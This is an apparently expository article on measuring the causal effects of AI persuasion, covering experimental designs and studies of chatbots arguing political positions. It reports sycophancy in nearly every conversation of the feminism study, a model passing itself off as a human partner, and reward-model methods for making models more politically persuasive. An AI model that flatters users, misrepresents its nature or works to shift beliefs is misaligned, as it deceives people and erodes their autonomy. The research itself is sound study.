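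Those two figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority of nearly 60 people averages out individual tastes. A fairer comparison is with the average share of people who chose the more popular argument, which was 65.2%. The model matched the majority's choice somewhat more often than a typical participant did, but with only 50 pairs, its 72.0% has a margin of error of about 12 points.

The researchers also removed one person at a time and tested whether the model agreed with the remaining participants at least as well as that person had. It did so in 84.1% of cases. The test counts a success whenever the model and the person make the same choice, so even a poor judge gets a high score. A judge that tossed a coin would side with the majority half the time. In the other half, it would still succeed whenever the person was also in the minority, which happens about 34.8% of the time, for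 a total of roughly 67%.

The check supports using GPT-5-mini as a rough guide to people's preferences on this topic. The study did not similarly check Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which judged the arguments about standardised tests, or Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged those about the meat tax. It also did not measure whether anyone's support for a plastics ban changed.

### Randomising every step

Bamberger and colleagues call for belief experiments and suggest randomising each step of the argument. Researchers would first have to cut the million sequences to a manageable set. They could keep four subtopics (marine life, the failure of recycling, costs to the public and the success of existing bans) and three structures that can open an argument ("Evidence shows that", "If" and "Importantly"). This leaves 12 combinations per step and 12³, or 1,728, three-step sequences. Concessions would need a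 separate experiment, because "However" makes little sense in the first step.

Next, the researchers replace the controller's choices with random draws. Each step gets one of the 12 combinations with equal probability, regardless of earlier steps, and the software no longer discards weak partial arguments. The quality of the first step therefore can't influence the choice of the second, which removes one concern about the regressions. Some arguments will return to the same subtopic. Forbidding this would reduce repetition, but the first choice would then limit the later ones, and the analysis would have to account for that.

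The model writes a new argument for each reader under the strict instructions. It needs a list of verified facts because it can't look anything up or check a claim. Researchers should inspect every argument before the survey. If one omits a step or changes the order, they should regenerate it using the order originally drawn.

Readers rate their agreement with the ban from 0 to 100, among questions on other issues, a few days before the experiment. They then read one argument and answer again, while a control group reads something unrelated. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* asked participants after each message they received in a conversation, but asking after every step could itself create an order effect.

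Write *Y*ᵢ(*a*ₖ = *a*, *b*) for the agreement reader *i* would report if step *k* used combination *a* and the other two steps used the pair of combinations *b*. The effect of using *a* instead of *a′* at step *k* is

*τ*ₖ(*a*, *a′*) = Σ_b Pr(*b*) × E[*Y*ᵢ(*a*ₖ = *a*, *b*) − *Y*ᵢ(*a*ₖ = *a′*, *b*)]

*b* has 12 × 12, or 144, possible values, each with a probability of 1/144. Because the draws are random, researchers can estimate *τ*ₖ by subtracting the average agreement of readers who got *a′* at step *k* from the average of those who got *a*. Adjusting for earlier answers makes the estimate more precise. To compare two subtopics, they calculate the same difference between readers who got one subtopic at step *k* and readers who got the other, whatever the structure.

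The measured effect of a choice at the first step includes its influence on how the model words later steps. Someone deciding how to start a generated argument needs to know this combined effect. To measure order alone, researchers can have the model write several self-contained versions of each step in advance, then assemble them at random.

Researchers can then compare a subtopic's advantage in different positions. Suppose marine life raises agreement by 2 points more than recycling does in the first step, but by only 0.5 points more in the last. If the effects of the steps simply add up, an argument that starts with marine life and ends with recycling will raise agreement by *τ*₁ − *τ*₃ = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points more than the reverse. If the steps affect one another, researchers have to compare the two arrangements directly.

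The following numbers are based on the earlier assumptions of 80% power to detect a 1-point difference and 15 points of scatter remaining after adjusting for earlier answers. They exclude the control group.

| Comparison | Readers needed |
|---|---|
| Two of the three structures at one step | 10,600 |
| Two of the four subtopics at one step | 14,100 |
| One subtopic's advantage over another in the first step and in the last | 28,200 |
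| One structure's advantage after two different preceding structures | 63,500 |
| Two of the original 100 combinations at one step | 352,800 |

The same readers can contribute to every comparison, so about 28,200 readers would be enough for the first three rows. Measuring transitions takes many more, because only a ninth of readers see any particular pair of structures one after the other. The reduced design also allows 27 comparisons between two structures or two subtopics at the same step. At the usual significance level, one or two of these would probably look significant even if none of the choices mattered, so the researchers should name their main comparisons in advance or use a stricter threshold.

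The results may not apply to arguments against the ban. Gong and colleagues found that reasoning and authority mattered more for predicting whether arguments for a claim succeeded, while evidence and appeals to reciprocity mattered more for arguments against one. Bamberger and colleagues generated only arguments in favour of their proposals, so an experiment should cover both sides and several issues.

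After estimating the effects, the researchers could pick the sequence with the highest predicted agreement and test it on new readers. This test matters because, in the veganism study, combining features that worked well on average didn't reliably improve the best arguments. One group would read the chosen sequence of three prewritten steps, and another would read the same steps in reverse order. About 7,100 readers would be enough to detect a difference of 1 point.

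## When the text answers back

A researcher can fix every step of a written argument before anyone reads it, but in a conversation, the participant helps write the text whose effect the researcher wants to measure.

In an example from Fresh and Shin, a therapist calms an uncivil chatbot and a troll provokes it, and both people then answer questions about democratic institutions. They probably had different views of democracy before the conversation, so comparing their answers to find the effect of the chatbot's rudeness would partly measure how the two people already differed.

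### Which effect does the study measure?

"The effect of an uncivil conversation" could mean several things. Write *A*ₜ for the chatbot's message at turn *t* and *H*ₜ for everything both sides have written before it. The policy π is the rule that turns *H*ₜ into *A*ₜ, and *Y* is the participant's answer in the final survey. Fresh and Shin define these effects, among others:

| Effect of | Notation | Question | Is it enough to randomise the prompt? |
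|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | E[*Y*(*z*) − *Y*(*z′*)] | What does it do to put someone in the uncivil condition? | Yes |
| Policy | E[*Y*(π) − *Y*(π′)] | What does it do to deploy one chatbot instead of another? | Yes, if the chatbot follows the same rule for everyone |
| Opening message | E[*Y*(*a*₀) − *Y*(*a*₀′)] | What does it do to start with an insult? | No, the opening message itself must be random |
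| Message at turn *t* | E[*Y*(*H*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *Y*(*H*ₜ, *a*ₜ′)] | What does an insult do at this point in this conversation? | No |
| Feature of the finished conversation | E[*Y*(*d*) − *Y*(*d′*)] | What does it do to have a more uncivil conversation? | No |

Assignment and policy often coincide, but a researcher can also keep the chatbot the same and randomise only what participants hear about it.

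A policy has a stable effect only if it stays the same throughout the study. It changes if the company updates the model halfway through, or if the chatbot keeps a record of which arguments worked on earlier participants who distrusted elections and reuses them. Even a stable policy produces many different conversations, and its effect is an average over all of them. Prompting the chatbot to be civil may also make it seem more expert and lengthen the conversation, so civility itself may not have caused the effect. The eight versions of a conversation in *Just the Facts* were policies in this sense.

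The opening message is easier to study because participants receive it before they have written anything. Researchers can randomise it as they would a leaflet, and the estimate includes the effects of any changes it causes later in the conversation. This advantage disappears if the participant writes first, because the chatbot's first message is then a reply.

Researchers need three assumptions to estimate the effect of a later message from ordinary transcripts. Chance alone must decide which message people with the same conversation history receive. The message must also mean the same thing to everyone with that history. Fresh and Shin point out that "I understand your concern about democratic institutions" sounds sincere after a respectful exchange and patronising after a string of dismissive replies. Finally, each message must sometimes follow that history. If the chatbot is never rude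 to someone who has been polite for ten minutes, researchers can't learn from its transcripts what rudeness would do at that point.

Fresh and Shin doubt that the first assumption holds, because the transcript may not fully capture a person's engagement or changing beliefs. This is a serious problem with human persuaders, who can respond to cues missing from the transcript, such as a sigh. But a chatbot that receives only text has no other information about the participant, so two people with identical transcripts are equally likely to get a given message, even if their characters differ. Hardly any two transcripts stay identical after the first exchange, however, so researchers have to group similar ones. People within a group may still differ in ways that influenced the chatbot's next message.

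Features of the finished conversation are the hardest to study because the participant helped produce them and because, as in written texts, they occur alongside other features. An uncivil conversation, for example, may also be longer and more emotional.

### How counting facts can mislead

Suppose 800 people, half of them receptive and half resistant, discuss the plastics ban with the same chatbot. Receptive people ask more questions, which the chatbot answers with facts, so three-quarters of their conversations contain many facts, compared with a quarter of resistant people's. Suppose also that the chat raises agreement by 8 points among receptive people and 2 points among resistant people, however many facts it contains.

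| | Many facts | Few facts |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive people | 300 people, 8 points | 100 people, 8 points |
| Resistant people | 100 people, 2 points | 300 people, 2 points |
| Everyone | 400 people, 6.5 points | 400 people, 3.5 points |

A researcher who counts facts in the transcripts will find that conversations with many facts are 3 points more persuasive. Concessions could misleadingly look persuasive if receptive people admit some doubts and the chatbot concedes points in return, or harmful if it concedes mainly to people who object.

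There is direct evidence that a person's wording changes what a model writes next. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) took messages that people had written to an AI assistant during a game, used a model to rewrite each one with a different conversational function, and replayed both versions from the same point in the conversation and game. The assistant responded differently to the rewritten messages, and this held across four models from three companies. Researchers can restart a model from the same point repeatedly, which they can't do with a person. This method can therefore show how the confounding arises, but not how a message affects someone's beliefs.

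Researchers faced the same problem before chatbots became common. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, studied a text-based crisis counselling service, where randomised trials are hard to run. They asked how to allocate counsellors according to their habits in past conversations, rather than what one message does, because the person now seeking help can't have caused those habits. *Estimating Causal Effects of Tone in Online Debates* (2019) tried to infer hidden differences between debaters, such as ideology, from their sequences of posts. It found that factual replies reduced later changes in writing style and sentiment, neither of which is a change in belief.

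### Randomising a single turn

A more reliable solution is to randomise the message itself. In the plastics chat, the software could wait until a participant objects to the cost of a ban, then choose at random between a concession and another fact of similar length. The chatbot then continues under its usual policy.

If the invented study assigned facts at random, half of the receptive people and half of the resistant ones would get many facts. Agreement would rise by 5 points both among people who got many facts and among those who didn't, correctly showing that the extra facts had no effect.

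The estimate applies only to moments when the software makes a random choice. Fresh and Shin write *Q*ₜ = 1 for a participant who is eligible at turn *t*, which makes the quantity

E[*Y*(*H*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *Y*(*H*ₜ, *a*ₜ′) | *Q*ₜ = 1]

If the software randomly chooses between conceding and adding a fact when someone has just complained about cost, the experiment measures the effect of conceding instead of adding a fact at that point. It does not measure the effect of conceding to people who never mentioned cost. The software must determine who is eligible before making the random choice, and the analysis must keep everyone who was eligible, including people who stopped replying after the concession.

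Eligibility also increases the number of people the researcher has to recruit. Under the earlier assumptions, detecting a 1-point difference between two messages takes about 7,100 eligible people. If only a third of participants are eligible because they object to the cost, the researcher has to recruit about 21,300.

A message's effect may depend on the tone of the conversation so far. Suppose an insult lowers trust in democratic institutions by 6 points in a polite conversation, 2 points in a tense one and 0 in a hostile one. If 50% of conversations are polite, 30% tense and 20% hostile, the insult lowers trust by 3.6 points on average. If 20% are polite, 30% tense and 50% hostile, the average drop is 1.8 points. Two studies could therefore report averages that differ by a factor of two even though the insult has the same effect in both studies at any given tone.

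Researchers still need many versions of each message, as they do with leaflets, because a concession may also sound more honest than a fact and suggest that the chatbot is listening.

### Several random choices in one conversation

In a sequential multiple-assignment randomised trial (SMART), researchers randomly assign participants at more than one point, and the later options can depend on how people responded to the earlier ones. Medical researchers use these trials to find out, for example, what to do when a first treatment fails.

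For the plastics ban, the software could randomly choose whether to open with evidence or with questions about the participant's views. People who object to the next message are then randomly given either a concession or more evidence, while everyone else continues as before. The trial can estimate the effect of each choice and compare whole strategies, such as "open with evidence, and concede if the person objects".

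Comparing strategies requires some care. Suppose 400 people start with evidence and half of them object. The following people had conversations that fit the strategy of conceding after an objection:

| Response to the evidence | People | Chance of getting these messages | Average agreement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No objection | 200 | 1/2 | 66 |
| Objection, followed by a concession | 100 | 1/4 | 54 |

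The simple average of these 300 people is 62. That is too high, because half of the objectors received more evidence instead and so are missing from the table. Inverse probability weighting corrects for this by counting each person as

weight = 1 / (probability of the messages that person received)

When replies are randomized at several turns, the probability of a given sequence is the product of the probabilities at each turn. People who didn't object count twice and objectors who got a concession count four times, which restores the even split between non-objectors and objectors. The weighted average for conceding is (400 × 66 + 400 × 54)/800, or 60. If objectors who received more evidence averaged 50, answering objections with evidence would average 58, and conceding would be better by 2 points.

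Researchers can use the same weights on transcripts in which nobody randomised the messages, but they have to estimate the probabilities. In the example about facts, a receptive person with many facts would count as 1/0.75, or 1.33 people, and a resistant person with many facts as 1/0.25, or 4 people. With these weights, the apparent 3-point effect would fall to zero. But this works only if the researcher knows who is receptive. If the only clue to that is a short early question and the analysis ignores it, the bias remains.

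With a chatbot, unlike a human persuader, a researcher can estimate the probabilities by stopping at a given point, having the model write 100 alternative replies to the same transcript and counting how many contain a concession. If only one does, a person who actually received a concession there would be weighted as about 100 people, and a few such cases could dominate the result. Researchers can avoid this by randomising between fixed options with known, reasonably even chances.

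Fresh and Shin also discuss limiting both sides to a menu of possible messages. The same sequences of messages then recur, which makes comparisons easier, but the exchange becomes less like a conversation.

### When only the prompt is random

If a study randomised only the prompt, researchers may still be able to estimate a feature's effect by treating the prompt as an instrument, meaning a random push towards that feature. Suppose a prompt that calls for facts raises the share of fact-filled conversations from 30% to 70% and average agreement by 1.2 points. Dividing 1.2 by the 0.4 increase in share gives an effect of 3 points among people whose conversations became fact-filled because of the prompt.

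This calculation assumes that the prompt influences beliefs only through the number of facts, which is hard to defend because a prompt usually changes much else about a conversation. If the prompt also makes the messages longer, and the extra length accounts for 0.4 of the 1.2 points, the effect of the facts is only 2 points. The method also assumes that the prompt never reduces the number of facts in anyone's conversation. Some people might respond to many statistics by changing the subject, and so end up with fewer facts than they would have had otherwise.

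### Asking after every message

Measuring beliefs only before and after a conversation doesn't show when they changed. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* introduces PersuasionTrace, a platform where participants give a new rating from 0 to 100 after each message from the persuader. In the standard version, participants rated a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid". GPT-5 then spent four turns arguing for the claim if their rating was 50 or below and against it otherwise. Other participants discussed a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job, or spoke with the model aloud. All three versions moved people's ratings further than a control chat on an unrelated subject. However, the published totals imply that the control group had only nine people, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

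K-means clustering sorted the participants into two groups by their ratings. In one, 44 people barely changed their ratings. In the other, 40 people changed theirs more than ten times as much on average, mostly in the early turns, then went part of the way back. This pattern would not show up in a study with a single final rating, and it suggests that a message's immediate effect can overstate what remains a few minutes later. It is weaker evidence that there are two kinds of people, because k-means divides any data into as many groups as the researcher requests, even if people vary smoothly from stubborn to persuadable.

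The analysis of rhetoric made little use of these detailed ratings. GPT-5.1 scored each of the persuader's messages from 0 to 2 for appeals to reason, emotion and credibility. The analysis averaged these scores over each conversation and related them to the total change in belief, so it can't show whether beliefs shifted immediately after an emotional message. Among the 32 participants in the standard version, the negative association between credibility appeals and belief change was only just significant (p = 0.048). Three independent tests would have about a 14% chance of producing at least one such result even if none of the appeals mattered. A similar result in 750 earlier debates makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't remove the confounding by participants' replies. Emotional appeals were more common in the conversations of people whose beliefs moved a lot, but they showed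 no clear relationship with total belief change among the 32.

PersuasionTrace would better suit an experiment that randomised the appeal at the second turn and compared the ratings given immediately afterwards. Some participants should give only a final rating, to check whether the repeated questions change the result.

The project also built a simulated participant that keeps an explicit record of related beliefs and updates it after each message. Another model rated how human-like the behaviour was, giving the simulation 81 out of 100, real participants 80, and an ordinary model playing a participant about 64. Because a model gave these ratings, they don't establish that the simulation predicts how arguments affect people.

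### A spoken conversation about feminism

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism. Beforehand and afterwards, the 616 participants rated from 0 to 10 whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. The researchers told the model to hold one of these positions or gave it no position. The conversations lasted about ten minutes on average, and participants could interrupt the model. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views.

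The instructions told the model to maintain its position if it was tenable, but didn't tell it to persuade anyone. Participants' opinions still moved towards the assigned position in both groups, and they moved further when the model argued that feminism had not gone far enough. Opinions moved towards that view even when the model had no assigned position. Frantzi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o already leaned that way and so argued for it more effectively. Participants may also have found that side easier to accept, or argued the model out of the other position, which its instructions allowed.

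Assignment was random, so the differences between groups show the effect of giving the model a position, but not which techniques produced that effect. To study the techniques, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro code all 452 conversations for six of them, including validation, new evidence, leading questions and reframing. Its codes agreed with a researcher's on 92% of judgements in 19 test transcripts. The model in the conversations used different techniques for the two positions, so the effects of technique and position are hard to separate.

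The transcripts also showed sycophancy, which here means protecting the user's opinion from any real challenge, either by agreeing or by softening every objection. It appeared in nearly every conversation and was associated with how people experienced the conversation, but not with opinion change. This doesn't show that sycophancy has no effect on beliefs, because there were few conversations without it to compare. Randomly assigning some people to a model that objects plainly would provide that comparison.

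### The same model, labelled human or AI

Participants' beliefs about the persuader can change how much they argue back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and tried to move them away from their initial view.

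People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. In pilot studies, people rated AI harder to persuade than humans, and many said it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino argues that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying with an AI. By arguing less, they come up with fewer reasons to keep their original view.

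Because the label was random, the experiment supports the claim that believing they were talking to an AI made people easier to persuade, provided the replies were otherwise alike. The researchers told the model to present itself as a person or as an AI, and that instruction could also have changed how it wrote. The explanation that people were easier to persuade because they argued less needs further evidence, since nobody randomised how much each person argued, and someone who is already half convinced will also argue less.

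Tomaino reports three further tests of this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when participants learned that it could be persuaded, and it also shrank when they had an explicit goal of persuading their partner. In both cases participants argued more. The AI lost its advantage when participants read a message they couldn't answer. All three results fit the explanation. The third test is especially useful because it removes arguing altogether, but it also removes everything else about the conversation, including the model's ability to adapt its replies.

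Adjusting these results for the number of objections in each transcript would hide part of the label's effect, because the label changed how often people objected. Those objections also affected the model's next messages, so people with different labels read different arguments from the same model.

Other experiments have produced mixed results on how much the label matters. In an experiment with 955 people, described in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and Alonso had a model argue against participants' conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs. They presented the model as either an AI tool or a human expert. The conversations weakened these beliefs, with no significant difference between the labels. Stanford (2025) reports that Tormala and Lu, by contrast, found people more receptive to an opposing view when the message came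 from an AI than when it came from a person, though being receptive to a view does not mean adopting it.

The difference between exercise and conspiracy theories may explain some of this. People can settle a factual dispute with evidence, whereas a preference for morning workouts depends mostly on reasons they supply themselves. The human label also differed between an expert and a fellow participant. An expert may seem almost as unlikely to give way as an AI, so people may not bother to argue with either, but they may think a fellow participant is worth the effort. An experiment could test both explanations by labelling the same model as an AI, an expert or another participant, and randomly assigning people to discuss either a factual claim or a matter of taste.

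## Which levers make language models politically persuasive

The conversation experiments described so far each changed one or two things about the chatbot, such as its label or the position it defended. In December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues published three much larger experiments in *Science*, which varied the model, its size, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant. They call these adjustable features levers. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues, with 42,357 people in the UK taking part, or 76,977 counting repeat participation.

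### The three experiments

Participants came from the survey site Prolific. Each was randomly assigned a policy, for instance that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They rated from 0 to 100 how far they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the second rating and averaged the three. Participants then explained their view in writing, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them, and answered the same questions again. They could stop after two turns and still get their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns. Most of the control group chatted about a neutral subject, such as cats or working from home.

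| Experiment | Issues | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| First, opening conversation | 10 | 75% a persuasive conversation with one of 13 models, 5% a persuasive message by GPT-4o, 20% control |
| First, second conversation | 697 | 90% a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o, 10% control |
| Second | 697 | 70% a small or large Llama 3.1 model in one of four training versions, 15% GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, 10% a test of invented information, 5% control |
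| Third | 697 | 80% GPT-4.5 or one of two versions of GPT-4o, 10% Grok-3, 5% a persuasive message by GPT-4.5, 5% control |

In each persuasive conversation, the model had a 50% chance of receiving personal information about the participant. Most models also got one of eight persuasion strategies at random. Because the software made these choices independently, the researchers could, for example, compare conversations with and without personal information while averaging over everything else.

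Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after their assignment. Dropout rates differed somewhat between groups, with 10.6% for the smallest model and 3.1% for the control group. The main results stayed the same when the researchers repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind.

The next table shows the main estimates. Each compares two versions of the persuader and gives the difference in agreement, in points on the 0–100 scale.

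| Change | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute, all models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Newer instead of older version of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 2.91 to 4.09 |
| Reward model, Llama models | 2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| Training on successful conversations, Llama models | 0.26 | −0.17 to 0.69 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
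| Conversation instead of a message, GPT-4o | 2.94 | 1.45 to 4.43 |
| Conversation instead of a message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 | 2.55 to 4.65 |
| Instructions to use information instead of basic instructions | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |

Which lever looks strongest depends on how much it is changed. Replacing the smallest open model with the largest raised the persuasive effect from 1.2 to 8.7 points, a larger increase than any in the table. Hackenburg and colleagues' claim that size matters less than training and prompting applies to further improvements to models that are already large.

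### Model size

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by its training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train it on its initial text. Developers then post-train the model so that it answers people rather than just continuing text. Comparing models from different companies mixes the effects of training compute and post-training. To separate them, the researchers gave ten open models from the Qwen1.5 and Llama 3 families the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations.

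Among these models, persuasion rose by 1.83 points for every tenfold increase in compute (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). The fitted line for the first experiment is

effect = 0.43 + 1.83 × log₁₀(*C*)

where *C* is the training compute in units of 10²¹ calculations. A model with half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, has a *C* of about 7. The line predicts an effect of 2.0 points, and the measured effect was 1.2. The largest model has 405 billion parameters and a *C* of 36,450. Its predicted effect is 8.8 points and its measured effect was 8.7.

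Among models with their developers' own post-training, persuasiveness rose by only 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. This doesn't show that size stops mattering in commercial models, because the study included few of them, outsiders had to estimate the compute used for most of them, and each company trains its models differently.

Two comparisons suggest how much that training matters. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. That gain is larger than the 3.19 points that the fitted line for all models predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. The other comparison has the advantage of a public underlying model, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. It moved agreement by 6.3 points with the researchers' basic post-training and by 8.7 points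 with its developer's post-training.

Neither comparison shows which part of the post-training made the difference. The forecast for larger models also assumes that the straight-line trend continues beyond the data. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which increasing model size brought diminishing returns for single persuasive messages, and they suggest that size may help more in conversations.

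### Training a model to persuade

The second experiment tested two ways of training a model specifically for persuasion. One was to train it to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations, chosen because people agreed more afterwards than their earlier answers, politics and other characteristics would predict. This training made no significant difference to persuasion. One possible reason is that some of these conversations succeeded because of something the researchers hadn't measured about the participant, such as an open mind, rather than because of what the model said.

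The other method used a reward model, which predicts how well a reply will work:

1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment and cut each one off after every turn. A conversation with seven turns gave seven examples of increasing length.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict from each example how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. It also learned to predict the participant's next message and ratings of the conversation, which helped to stop it from fitting accidental details of the examples.
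3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies at every turn, or 20 in the third experiment.
4. The reward model scored the replies, and the software sent the participant the one with the highest score.

This raises persuasion without changing the model that writes the replies. How much it helps depends on how different the replies are and how accurately the reward model ranks them. If the effects of possible replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and the scores correlate with the true effects at *ρ*, picking the best-scoring of 12 replies gains on average

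1.63 × *ρ* × *σ*

If the replies' persuasive effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and a correlation of 0.3 with the reward model's scores, picking the highest-scoring of 12 replies gains about 0.24 points per turn, or 1.7 points over seven turns if the gains add up. Writing 20 replies instead of 12 would raise the expected top score only from 1.63 to 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the replies are nearly identical, even selection with a perfect reward model gains little.

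That may be why the method added 2.32 points to the Llama models but only 0.63 to commercial ones, whose replies Hackenburg and colleagues think are more consistent. The small Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 5.9 to 9.0 points, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.6 in the same experiment. Someone with modest resources could therefore match a much larger model of that period, if they had tens of thousands of earlier conversations to learn from. The reward model could choose only among replies written with the same strategy, so a version that also chose the strategy might do better.

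### Personal information

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising the conversation. In the first experiment, the model's instructions included the participant's initial rating and written reasons. In later experiments, they also used details such as age, party and trust in AI when training models to imitate successful conversations and when training the reward model. On average, personal information raised the effect by 0.43 points from a base of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point.

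This measures the benefit of having the information in advance. It doesn't measure the benefit of adapting to a person, because a model without the information could still respond to what the participant wrote.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared tailored and general arguments in a way that partly avoids this problem, since some participants read only a single message. GPT-4 argued against people's existing views on immigration in one experiment (1,862 people) and on teachers' personal political views in the classroom in the other (1,819 people). It used one of four formats:

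- a general message
- a message tailored to the participant's background and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions to help participants find their own reasons to change their minds

The researchers expected persuasion to increase in that order. Instead, most formats moved attitudes by similar amounts, about 2.5 to 4 points. The motivational interview was often the weakest format, and it had no significant effect on attitudes about immigration.

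Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points between formats. Their result is therefore compatible with the larger study's gain of 0.43 points, which they would probably have missed. They also had a model summarise the main argument of each text in one sentence, and the summaries looked much the same in all four formats. Tailoring seems to have changed GPT-4's presentation more than its main argument. A persuader that picked a different argument for each reader might gain more from tailoring.

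Earlier studies of political microtargeting, which means fitting messages to small groups or individuals, disagreed about whether it works, perhaps partly because they measured different outcomes. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes research in which people rated political adverts matched to their personality as more persuasive than general ones. Such ratings often fail to predict belief change.

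Personalisation can help only if different people respond best to different messages. Blumenau and Lauderdale's British results suggest that they mostly don't, since arguments that were strong for one audience tended to be strong for others. The small gain from using personal information is consistent with this.

### Conversation, and what remained a month later

The two studies disagree about whether conversation persuades people more than a single message. Conversation was more persuasive by about 3 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments but had no clear advantage in Argyle and colleagues' smaller study. The conversations in the smaller study lasted at most a few minutes, compared with an average of nine in the larger one, and the smaller study used an older model and covered only two issues. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

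A month after the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the same issues again. Among those who returned, conversations with GPT-4o had initially raised agreement by 8.8 points, and 3.2 points of that remained (95% interval 2.1 to 4.2). The single message had raised it by 6.1 points, and 3.0 remained (1.5 to 4.5). The advantage of conversation had therefore almost disappeared, although the intervals are wide enough to allow an advantage of a point or two. The effect of the second conversation, which covered many more issues, fell from 9.0 to 3.8 points.

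About 40% of a conversation's effect thus lasted a month. OpenAI had found much less persistence in an earlier test of spoken arguments with over 3,800 Americans. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that a week later the effect was 0.8% for voice conversations and −0.72% for audio clips. The immediate effect of the voice conversations was also weaker, at only 65% of that of conversations with another person.

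The follow-up didn't test whether the other levers have lasting effects. A reward model trained on answers people give right after a conversation could favour replies whose effects fade quickly.

### Eight strategies

The strategies came from political persuasion research, and each except the basic one was a paragraph of instructions to the model. The table ranks them by their average effect relative to the basic instructions. The last column gives the average number of factual claims the model made per conversation in the third experiment.

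| Strategy | Instructions to the model | Difference in points (95% interval) | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with facts, evidence and research the person is unlikely to know | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Switch freely between the other strategies | 1.37 (0.92 to 1.81) | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | 1.26 (0.81 to 1.71) | 12.8 |
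| Norms | Show that similar or respected people agree | 0.04 (−0.41 to 0.49) | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell stories about people's experiences | −0.02 (−0.47 to 0.43) | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Find out the person's values and connect the policy to them | −0.78 (−1.23 to −0.33) | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out and reflect the person's views before arguing | −1.53 (−1.97 to −1.09) | 2.4 |

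Compared with the control group, the basic instructions moved agreement by 8.3 points and the information strategy by 10.6. The best and worst strategies differed by 3.8 points, so even deep canvassing, the worst, persuaded people. In the debate strategy, the model could use 13 of Blumenau and Lauderdale's 14 types of appeal, all except attacks on opponents.

The ranking wasn't the same every time. In the opening conversation of the first experiment, debate was slightly more persuasive than information (1.97 and 1.41 points above the basic instructions). Deep canvassing was 0.7 points worse than the basic instructions in the second experiment but 3.5 points worse in the third, which used only commercial models.

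To check that the models followed their instructions, the researchers had GPT-4o score 1,000 conversations on every strategy. Under each set of instructions, the intended strategy scored highest. The researchers didn't compare these scores with human ratings.

Deep canvassing and moral reframing both require the model to start by asking questions, which leaves fewer turns for arguments than other strategies do. The motivational interview in Argyle and colleagues' experiments had the same limitation, and GPT-4 offered no new arguments in it. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether listening or moral appeals work in general. A fairer comparison would give every strategy the same amount of time to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues add that people may see an AI as less empathetic than a human canvasser, and that these strategies might work better when a person uses them.

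The ranking also covers only what people say they support. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) has since compared eight strategies in conversations linked to real UK petitions.

### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the information strategy was the most persuasive because it made the models supply more facts. To test this, they measured information density, the number of checkable factual claims a model makes in a conversation. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from 668,823 messages, leaving out obvious statements and common knowledge. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with the average of two professional fact-checkers' counts.

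Strategies that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.77. The interval is wide (0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight strategies. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in agreement (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

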